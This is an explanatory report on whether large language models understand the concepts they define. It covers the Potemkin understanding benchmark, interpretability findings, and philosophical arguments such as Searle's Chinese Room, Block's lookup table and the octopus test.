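# Do large language models understand the concepts they can state, and can this be checked from the inside?

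## What it means to understand a concept, and how a language model works

Large language models, which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that write text one piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of human writing. When asked what a haiku is, or what economists mean by a Nash equilibrium, a model will nearly always give a definition that a teacher would accept, but it may then get a simple case of the concept wrong. Some researchers think the models only reproduce the wording of people who understand the concepts. Others think training builds structures inside the models that deserve comparison with human understanding, and that researchers can find and test those structures.

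*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, to explain the ABAB rhyming scheme. It correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", so "about" would have fit, but GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

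Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers, which is probably too strong a claim about a single slip. People who know the rule sometimes write bad rhymes, and in most accents "soft" shares a vowel with "frost" and "lost", which end the second and fourth lines. The example matters mainly because the same researchers found such errors to be common across seven models.

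The exchange also separates three questions: whether the model can state the concept, whether it can use it, and whether anything inside the model represents it. GPT-4o could state the concept but used it with mixed success, failing to produce a rhyme and then correctly judging that it had failed. The exchange leaves the third question open, because Mancoridis and colleagues used their models through online interfaces and saw only the text output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal computations of a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They found that candidate rhyme words for the end of a line of verse were active before the model had written the line's first word, and that these candidates shaped the whole line. Failing to produce a rhyme is therefore weak evidence that a model has no internal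 representation of rhyme.

This report uses "concept" as Mancoridis and colleagues do, to mean a set of rules for sorting cases. Haiku is a concept because rules determine which poems count as haikus. The year of Abraham Lincoln's birth is a fact rather than a concept, because it doesn't sort anything.

### How a language model works

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens *j*. The system draws one token from the likely candidates, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the text is complete. None of this involves sound, so a text-only model can learn about rhyme only from spelling, poems and written descriptions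 of pronunciation.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) follows a single token through the model. The model first converts the token into a vector, a long list of numbers that carries general information about the token regardless of the surrounding tokens. The vector then passes through a stack of processing blocks, each with two layers. The first, the attention layer, copies in information from earlier tokens. If "water", "mud" and "fish" came before, it shifts the vector for "bank" towards the side of a river and away from finance. The second layer, a multi-layer perceptron, works on one token's vector at a time. It combines the information gathered by attention and adds related information stored in the model, so that a vector strongly marked as "cat" also acquires "mammal" and "furry". Each block adds its result to the vector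 rather than replacing it. After the last block, the model converts the vector into scores for the next token.

A language model's weights are easy to confuse with its activations. The weights are the strengths of the connections in the network, and they hold what the model has learned. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. The activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text. They change with every text and show which learned information the model is using at that moment.

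A language model is first trained to predict the next token in ordinary text, without hand-written rules for particular subjects such as haikus. For each token, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

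This simple goal encourages what Beckmann and Queloz call the deflationary view, that a language model is a much larger version of older programs that counted how often words follow one another. After "The best pet is a", such a program looks up whether "dog" or "cat" came next more often. Beckmann and Queloz reply that we can infer little from the goal of training about how a network reaches it. Word counts and memorised passages will help a network predict to some extent. But if tracking what a text is about improves prediction further, training will favour weights that do that too. Whether it has done so in a given model has to be investigated.

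After this first stage, which developers call pretraining, a model does little except continue text. It may well respond to a question with a list of further questions. Developers therefore train it again, first on sample conversations and then on scores for its own answers. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. This later training affects what a test of understanding measures, because it can reward a clear, confident definition whether or not the model can apply the concept.

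Many newer models also write out reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, one of the seven models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested, does this. Every token of the reasoning becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can write "soft", compare it with "out" and try another word. GPT-4o gave its answer directly and compared the words only when asked.

### Four accounts of understanding

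Whether a model understands depends in part on what understanding is, and philosophers have several answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) surveys them. Most of this work concerns understanding why things happen or understanding other people, so it has to be extended somewhat to cover understanding a concept such as ABAB rhyme.

Some philosophers treat understanding as an ability. Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld argue that people who understand something can do things that others cannot, such as apply it to new cases and draw new inferences. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen. Alison Hills calls this ability cognitive control. In her example, someone could accept on trust that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim idea of how the reason supports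 the conclusion. Hills argues that to understand the claim, the person must be able to work with that connection and infer further things from it. Linda Zagzebski adds that people must be able to explain what they understand. She argues that a person may know the sex of a chick without being able to say how they know, but it sounds odd to say that someone understands the American Civil War and cannot explain it. Stephen Grimm disagrees, and thinks people can understand something without being able to put that understanding into words.

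Hills's example shows why a correct definition proves little by itself. We accept one from people anyway, and Mancoridis and colleagues suggest this works because people misunderstand concepts in a few consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will state the rule wrongly and write every haiku wrongly in the same way, so one question exposes the error. A forum post, *Let’s look at another “LLMs lack true understanding” paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without deep understanding. This weakens the claim that a definition guarantees understanding in people, but a definition may still be better evidence in a person than in a system that has absorbed thousands of textbook definitions.

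This account is the best suited to testing, because we can give the model new cases and count how many it gets right. But any test covers a tiny share of the possible cases, and right answers can come from the wrong kind of process. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It would pass the test, but few people would say that it understands.

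On a second account, to understand is to grasp connections. Jonathan Kvanvig describes it as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information that a person believes. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, Grimm (2014) argues instead that we understand the actual causal relationships in the world and, more broadly, what depends on what. A mind that has grasped such a structure can anticipate whether and how a change in one part will alter the others. Hills partly belongs here too, since she describes an ability to handle a connection. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa doubt that any of this takes a special mental power. They point out that ordinary knowledge already requires a person to keep track of changes in the world.

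A model's behaviour can partly show whether it understands these connections. If the rhyme scheme changes from ABAB to AABB, a model that understands how the parts are connected should fill the gap with a different word. Testing many such changes can show whether the answers shift correctly, but not what produced the shifts, because many different procedures give the same outputs for the same inputs. Researchers can learn more by altering one of the model's internal states and checking whether the states and answers that should depend on it change accordingly.

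On the third account, understanding a word requires contact with the things it refers to, so a speaker who understands "cat" must stand in some suitable relation to cats. Grimm's version of the second account is similar but doesn't require direct contact, since a person can grasp the layout of a city through a representation of it, such as an accurate street map. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. Experiments are good at finding vehicles. They can show that a pattern of activations appears when a text mentions cats, and that removing the pattern changes the model's output. These results don't settle whether the pattern represents cats or the word "cat" and the words that appear with it, because philosophers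 have not agreed on what gives a representation its content.

Finally, some philosophers tie at least one kind of understanding to conscious experience. McSweeney, in *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, uses the story of Mary, a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white laboratory and then sees a red rose. Mary may learn no new fact, yet she grasps redness for the first time. Grasping redness in this way differs from the "aha" feeling that often comes with insight. De Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift and are badly wrong. No current test would settle whether a language model has an experience like Mary's. A model that has learned from millions of human reports of experience can produce such reports whether or not it has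 the experience.

Whichever of the four accounts is right, one can still object that language models acquired whatever understanding they have in the wrong way, by guessing words. Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters how people come to understand something. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn a history book full of errors into a true account, and holds that this reader can still come to understand the history. Duncan Pritchard replies that understanding has to come from a reliable source. Learning to predict a vast body of text depends less on luck than the reader's misreading does, but how reliable a source it is will vary with the subject.

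### Features, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use the second account, that to understand is to see connections. They sort researchers' findings about connections inside language models into three tiers.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding. A model reaches it when it forms a feature, a pattern in its activations that responds to one entity or property in whatever form it appears. Researchers detect these patterns with auxiliary networks and small classifiers. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, responds to the name, to "the colored bridge in SF", to descriptions in other languages and to photographs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of a common space of meanings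 beneath the languages. Although Anthropic is interpreting its own model, the sharing itself is hard to reconcile with a system that only counts words.

Beckmann and Queloz call the next tier state-of-the-world understanding. At this tier, the model links features to reflect facts about the world, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist or that the bridge is in San Francisco. These links differ from those that are part of a concept's definition, such as the link between "bachelor" and "unmarried", although Beckmann and Queloz grant that the border may be blurred. The tier also covers models that track a changing situation, such as the position in a board game, by updating an internal picture of it.

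A model reaches principled understanding, the highest level, when it stops relying on stored cases and computes the answers by a compact procedure that covers them all. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. It first memorised its training examples and later developed a circuit (a set of connected parts) that also gave the right answers for sums it had never seen.

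The tiers build on one another, since a model cannot link features it has not formed. The internal evidence therefore has a natural order, from concepts through facts to principles. The labels need some care, because the Golden Gate Bridge is a single object, while ABAB is a rule, and a model needs something from every tier to follow it. It needs a feature that responds to rhyme, the facts about which English words rhyme with "out", and a procedure that, at the end of the third line, goes back to the first line and not the second, whatever the words are. GPT-4o's "soft" could come from a fault in any of these. It would also be expected if "frost" and "lost" had influenced the choice more than the rule did, but that is a guess that could be checked only by looking inside the model.

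Anyone who thinks understanding requires reference or consciousness can accept every finding in the three tiers and still deny that the models understand. In Beckmann and Queloz's account, lower mechanisms such as memorised passages and crude shortcuts keep operating alongside the features and circuits. These mechanisms vary widely in quality and mostly work separately, and the model's answer emerges from all of them together. A model can therefore contain a circuit for a rule while other mechanisms outweigh it on a particular question. Behaviour is a useful guide to when this happens. Williams and colleagues recommend studying odd cases and patterns of breakdown, because different procedures tend to fail in different places.

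## Whether meaning can be learned from text

Some philosophers and linguists argue that a program trained on text cannot understand it, however well the program answers. Three thought experiments, often cited together, have shaped this debate. The Chinese Room is about computer programs in general, the lookup table is about what good conversation can prove, and the octopus is about learning from text alone. They rest on different premises, so a change in how developers train models can undermine one without affecting the others.

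### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The programs could answer questions such as whether he ate the hamburger, which isn't stated in the story. Supporters concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

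Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching one set of symbols with another by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes other symbols out. Unknown to him, the sheets that come in contain a story and questions about it, and the sheets he sends out contain answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument runs:

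1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese, and the same holds for any other program.

His explanation is that a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (a connection between the symbols and what they are about). He thinks that brains are machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could also understand, but he denies that running the right program would be enough. A language model fits the thought experiment well, because a person with enough time could compute its next token by hand, multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, without finding out what the conversation was about.

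The best-known reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the man now has two systems in him, one for English and another for Chinese. Searle finds this implausible, because the English system connects "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He adds that if turning inputs into the right outputs were enough for understanding, we would have to say that a stomach understands, since it also processes information at some level of description.

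Searle assumes here that if the man doesn't understand, nothing he carries out in his head can understand either, but this doesn't follow. A man could work through a chess program by hand, with the moves coded as numbers, and produce a good game without ever learning that he was playing chess. We can therefore infer little from his ignorance about what the whole process achieves. However, the systems reply only removes an objection. The only reason it offers to believe that the system understands is that the system gives good answers, and the original question was whether good answers are enough.

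Others suggested a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines replacing the nerve cells with water pipes, whose valves a man opens and shuts according to instructions, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. His argument therefore applies equally to a crude table of answers, a language model with rich internal concepts and a perfect simulation of a brain. Anyone who accepts it will think that behavioural tests and studies of activations both measure something other than understanding. It will persuade mainly those who find it obvious that the pipes, taken together, understand nothing.

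### Block's lookup table

In 1981 Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, set out in full how Blockhead, his lookup-table machine, would work. He supposes that a team of programmers lists every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the tester's next sentence, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types out the fourth. The argument runs:

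1. The machine would reply sensibly to anything a person could type in an hour.
2. The machine has no intelligence, because the programmers thought of everything clever in its replies.
3. So sensible replies don't make a machine intelligent, and it also matters how the machine produces them.

Unlike Searle, Block does not object to programs as such, and he allows that engineers might build an intelligent machine by giving it ways to learn and solve problems. His conclusion is a reason to look inside a model, and it is compatible with the view that language models understand.

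Block's argument does not depend on whether anyone could build the table. He is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. If that definition were right, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, so Block needs only to describe such a machine without contradiction. His own estimate suggests that the table would be too large to build. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, arbitrarily as he admits, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. This gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

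The size of the table matters a great deal for machines that exist. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports a reply to Searle based on this size. Searle's critics said that he encourages us to picture a very simple program, something like a giant table. That table might well understand nothing, but it could not fit in the observable universe. To explain how a compact program could hold the same conversation, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and has ways of learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. The reply implies that two programs with identical behaviour could differ in whether they have a mind, and that the efficient one would have a mind because it was efficient.

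The reply is easier to accept as a claim about evidence. A model with a trillion weights stores 10^12 numbers, far too few to hold a separate reply for each of 10^1500 conversations, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) rejects the idea that a model is a giant lookup table, but grants that models repeat some passages from their training data.

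But ruling out the table doesn't establish that a model has concepts. Block points out that a machine only has to do as well as ordinary people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a small set of stored conversations plus some tricks might be enough. He has in mind the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and turning the user's statements back into questions. Behavioural tests can help rule this out for a language model if the questions are new enough that stored answers and familiar shortcuts won't work.

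McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions the premise that the table would lack intelligence. McDermott supposes that scientists have a working computer model of a human mind. An automatic procedure could work out more and more of the program's answers in advance until only a table remained, so nobody would have to think up the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credited the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. We therefore cannot dismiss the table out of hand, though the argument may also show that intuitions about objects larger than the universe are a poor guide. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks its use of language shows this, rather than its inner workings. If so, a thorough enough behavioural test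 could reveal the lack of intelligence without our having to look inside the machine, as Block thinks we must.

### The octopus and the stochastic parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed the octopus test in 2020. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe it, two people stranded on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually impersonates one of them. It manages small talk. But when the other islander asks for help against a bear, the deception breaks down, because the octopus has never had access to the world that the words are about. The argument can be put like this:

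1. Meaning connects language with things outside language.
2. A system trained on text has access only to form, that is, to which words occur with which.
3. Form alone, in any quantity, doesn't reveal the connection.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

Stevan Harnad had made a similar point in 1990 by imagining someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more words that the learner cannot read. In 2021 Bender and other colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that put words together by probability without reference to meaning. Lin notes that the phrase began as shorthand for a much wider critique, which also covered the scale of the models, the sources of their data and the harms of human-like text. People now use it mostly to say that the models don't understand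 language.

The bear is a rather poor example because the octopus fails partly for lack of conversation about bears, whereas a language model can learn from the great deal that people have written about them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, restate the argument with an example that avoids this problem. If the octopus had to work out which object is a coconut, its skill with the word "coconut" would not help. The word's links to other words would not help either, because the octopus has never encountered the things those words stand for.

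### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill defend conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. They reject the premise that meaning depends on a connection with things outside language. For example, we would recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, one larger than a house, or a pheromone that intelligent ants used as a stamp, although we have never considered these before. We can do this because we know that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards appeared as a new way to pay, nobody needed to learn separately that they could buy a stamp with one.

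Some meaningful phrases refer to nothing. There is no "King of San Francisco", yet we can reason about where he would live. Two phrases can also differ in meaning while referring to the same thing. "Morning star" and "evening star" both name Venus, but people once thought they named different objects.

These cases show that reference isn't the whole of meaning, but they don't show that a speaker could do without reference for every concept, and Piantadosi and Hill don't claim this. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. On their view, the octopus understands "coconut" incompletely, as people understood "water" incompletely before they learned that it was H2O. But the octopus lacks more than those people did. People who had never heard of hydrogen could still find water and drink it, while the octopus couldn't recognize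 a coconut even if one were nearby.

Even if meaning consists in conceptual roles, a model still has to recover those roles from text. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text carries traces of the concepts that shaped it, and compare this to the way physicists can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's path. They also cite a result from the mathematics of dynamical systems, that a record of a single changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions. Their third example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often arranges a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs, although it was given no data on zinc ions. AlphaFold learned from protein structures rather than sentences, so this is only an analogy. Still, the examples weaken any claim to know in advance that a learner cannot recover what shaped its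 data.

An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick bears directly on whether language models have learned meaning from text. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Patel and Pavlick showed the text-only model GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid written out as text. GPT-3 then handled direction words that hadn't appeared in the examples, even after the researchers rotated the whole grid, but it failed when they scrambled which words went with which directions. We should expect these results if the model had already learned how directions relate to one another and needed only a few examples to match them to the grid. However, the grid was itself text, so the experiment tested whether GPT-3 could connect words to a described space, not to physical space.

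It's also doubtful that relations among words can determine what the words refer to. According to inferentialism, a close relative of conceptual role theory, an expression's meaning lies in the inferences it supports. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even on this view, meaning requires some interaction with the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat". A model could learn from text that left and right are opposites, that facing the other way swaps them, and that the heart lies slightly to the left. It still couldn't tell which side "left" names unless it could already find a heart, or something else on a known side.

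### How a model's words could refer to things

Some philosophers accept that meaning needs reference and argue that language models can refer to things. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), whose argument van Duijn and colleagues summarise, note that we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because we belong to a linguistic community in which his name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to things in much the same way.

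It is unclear what a speaker must do to belong to a linguistic community. A parrot that squawks "Peano" doesn't refer to anyone, and plausibly a speaker must at least intend to use the name as others do. Piantadosi and Hill think language models meet a modest version of this requirement because their words, unlike a parrot's, are produced partly by structured internal states. A critic can accept that these states exist but deny that they are intentions, so the disagreement about understanding becomes one about intention.

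Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can give a model's internal states the function of representing things in the world. They use "function" in a sense familiar from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, if a state inside a model varies with whether a city is a capital, and training preserved that state because it led to correct answers about capitals, then the state's function is to track whether a city is a capital. When it responds to Sydney as a capital, it performs that function badly, and in that sense the model has misrepresented Sydney.

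Training a model to predict text may not be enough to give a state this function. It rewards whatever helps predict the next token, so a sceptic can say that the state's function is to track what people write about cities. The case is stronger for training on human feedback, because raters can mark an answer down for being false. But raters also reward answers that merely look true, and if training preserved a state for that reason, its function would be to please the raters.

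Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, argues against Mollo and Millière that feedback training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its core grasp of meaning largely unchanged. His reason is that earlier GPT models showed similar abilities without it. Lin stresses that feedback training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. The two claims are compatible if the changes are small. Neither settles the disagreement, because a state's function may depend on its history. If it does, feedback could give a state a new function by preserving it for a new reason, even if the state barely changes.

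### What images, tools and feedback change

Many current models learn from images and sound as well as text, and developers connect them to tools that let them act. These changes weaken the octopus argument most, because such models no longer have access only to text. A model that learns from captioned photographs can link the word "coconut" to what coconuts look like. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software, can delete a file and then fail to open it, which gives it feedback on the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues, who give the file example, note that this feedback reaches the model mostly as more text, that it changes the weights only if developers use it in further training, and that nothing physical is at stake for the model. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether acting in this way changes the concepts a model learned from text.

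The Chinese Room argument doesn't depend on the training data. Searle considered a robot with a television camera and motors, and replied that the man inside would just receive more symbols, some of which happened to come from the camera, and send out others that moved the legs. A neural network also receives a photograph as numbers, so his premises apply to it unchanged. Block's argument also applies to machines with senses. He reasons that a being whose senses register only limited detail could receive only a finite number of input sequences in a given time. Programmers could in principle list them all and build a robot that acts intelligently in every situation by looking up what to do.

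Tools also make it less clear what might be doing the understanding. Lin cites GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The improvement came from the databases, so any understanding it reflects belongs to the model and the databases together. The systems reply makes the same argument about the Chinese room. This matters for tests of concepts, because a model that uses a rhyming dictionary to fill the gap in an ABAB poem gives little evidence of its own grasp of rhyme.

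### Where researchers stand

In a 2022 survey, researchers in language technology were almost evenly split on whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer discussed the result in 2023 and suggested that the question may have no single answer because there are different kinds of understanding. The survey records only opinion at the time, and its question doesn't cover the many models today that learn from more than text.

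In 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that models which write one token after another lack, in principle, an internal model of how the world works, and he proposed a different design for future systems. His objection is to the architecture, so adding images to the training data would not by itself answer it. Researchers have since found small networks that keep track of a board game while predicting moves. This is hard to reconcile with a limit in principle, but the weaker claim that language models do this unreliably could still be true.

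Two works from 2026 reject the idea that a language model must either merely imitate text or have a mind. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that training on text produces conceptual structure that mirrors aspects of the world, but that how models use this structure remains sensitive to surface statistics. Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which involves a body and experience. Lin holds that current models have substantial functional understanding in limited areas but no human-like understanding.

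Lin's distinction is useful because researchers can test functional understanding one task at a time. It won't satisfy Searle, who thinks a program understands only metaphorically, the way an automatic door "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell. It also doesn't settle how many failures are compatible with functional understanding. GPT-4o used the ABAB rule appropriately when it explained the scheme, but not when it wrote "soft". To decide whether such a mixture counts as understanding, researchers need a standard for appropriate use, and the most natural one is the performance of people who understand the concept.

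## Testing whether a model can use a concept it has defined

Teachers use exams because they cannot ask a student about every case. A few questions are enough if the people who answer them correctly nearly always understand the subject. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* notes that this assumption is imperfect even for people, since exams favour people who are good at taking them, and that nobody is sure what a language model's high score on the same exam measures. Mancoridis and colleagues state a condition under which an exam designed for people is also valid for a model, and test whether models meet it.

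### When an exam for people is valid for a model

For a concept such as haiku, let X be the set of all texts relevant to it, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each text in X the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Mancoridis and colleagues write F_h for the set of interpretations that people can have, including f*, and assume this set is small.

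A keystone is a minimal set S of texts such that if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*. Every mistaken interpretation that people hold gives a wrong answer to at least one keystone question, so a person who answers them all correctly must have the correct interpretation.

Suppose that people understood "haiku" in only three ways: correctly, as three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, or wrongly, as either three lines of 5, 8 and 5 or any poem of three lines. If we show people a 5-8-5 poem and ask whether it is a haiku, only those with the correct interpretation will say no, so this one question is a keystone. A model that accepts only 5-7-5 and 5-9-5 poems would also correctly say no, but its rule matches none of the three human interpretations. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind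 them. Formally, if f is the model's interpretation and f* the correct one, the model has potemkin understanding when f(x) = f*(x) for every x in a keystone but f ≠ f*. Each text on which f and f* differ, such as a 5-9-5 poem, is a potemkin.

Keystones are valid tests for models if every interpretation in F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, is also in F_h. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether models sort cases as people do. If the condition fails, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on another sample from the same source, but we can no longer infer from the exam that the model will handle the concept well elsewhere.

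The definition is strict because a single wrong answer anywhere in X makes f differ from f*. Most experts would not meet it either, so it is more useful to measure how often a model is wrong. The definition also assumes that each text gets one fixed value. A model that calls a poem a haiku in one conversation and denies it in the next doesn't have a single f, so strictly speaking the definition doesn't apply to it.

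### Whether a definition is a keystone for people

Mancoridis and colleagues use the definition of a concept as its keystone, because we trust that people who can clearly define a haiku understand it. Physics teachers have good reason to doubt that this holds in their own subject. In 1992, David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test about force and motion that requires almost no calculation. One question in its later version asks how the forces compare when a large truck and a small car collide head-on. They are equal according to Newton's third law, but many students who can recite the law answer that the truck exerts the greater force. When Eric Mazur gave the test to his physics class at Harvard, a student asked him whether to answer according to what he had taught or the way the student usually thought about such things.

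These students have an interpretation in F_h that gets the definition right and the collision wrong, so the definition alone is not a keystone for Newton's third law. They are also evidence against the claim that no human would explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. However, the physics test supports another part of the argument. Its designers could write tempting wrong answers in advance because students' errors come from a fairly small number of common beliefs, such as the belief that the heavier object exerts more force. A teacher who knows these beliefs can add the truck question and get a better keystone. Students and models can both recite a rule and misapply it, so if they differ, it is probably in whether the models' errors follow such a pattern.

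Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need more than a definition, and they simulated larger ones. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it answered ten further classification questions correctly. Among the concepts that models had defined correctly, the score was 0.19. When the keystone also required four correct classifications, the score rose to 0.40, which they call a modest gain. But ten correct answers is a demanding standard. If each answer is independent, someone who is right 90% of the time would pass only 35% of the time. On the same assumption, a score of 0.19 corresponds to about 85% accuracy per question, and 0.40 to about 91%. Models that passed the larger keystones therefore seem to have handled those concepts rather well, though not perfectly.

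### The 32 concepts and the tasks

The main benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices), such as Nash equilibrium; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Seven models each defined all 32 concepts, and Mancoridis and colleagues graded the 224 definitions themselves. To pass, a definition of a Shakespearean sonnet had to give the full rhyme scheme and specify iambic pentameter throughout.

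The models then had to use the concepts. In the classification task, a model labelled each example as an instance of the concept or not. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, so that the models could not have memorised them. Doctoral students in economics wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each writer showed a particular bias.

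In the generation task, a model had to produce an instance of the concept that also met other constraints. A literary prompt might ask for an example about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity". In game theory, the model might have to write a payoff table with no repeated numbers. For the biases, it had to illustrate two while avoiding a third.

In the editing task, a model had to change an example so that it fit, or did not fit, the concept. It might fill a gap in a haiku, or write a line of dialogue that makes it obvious that a Reddit poster was not catastrophising. For both generation and editing, the researchers graded the literary answers, a computer program graded the game theory answers, and psychologists graded the answers on biases.

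The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly, or about 211 out of 224. For these concepts, the researchers calculated a potemkin rate, based on the share of questions that the model then answered wrongly. The rate was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (One copy of the published version gives 0.44 for classification, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

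These figures are not on the same scale. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 the score for guessing:

potemkin rate = 2 × share of wrong answers

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the classifications were wrong. The rates for generation and editing are not doubled, so the models got 40% of those tasks wrong. Doubling is a reasonable way to compare a yes-or-no task with one where guessing rarely works, but a reader who takes 0.55 to mean 55% wrong answers will think the models did worse than chance. Doubling also assumes that guessing gets half of the questions right. That holds for literature and game theory, where each concept had five true and five false examples, but the psychologists' votes decided the balance for the Reddit posts.

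### What could explain the wrong answers

Some of the errors were on easy questions. GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a wrong answer, although any number between 5 and 9 would have worked. It also correctly defined the relationship between an uncle and a nephew, then wrongly answered whether a family made up of a mother, her three adult children and the wife of one of them included such a pair.

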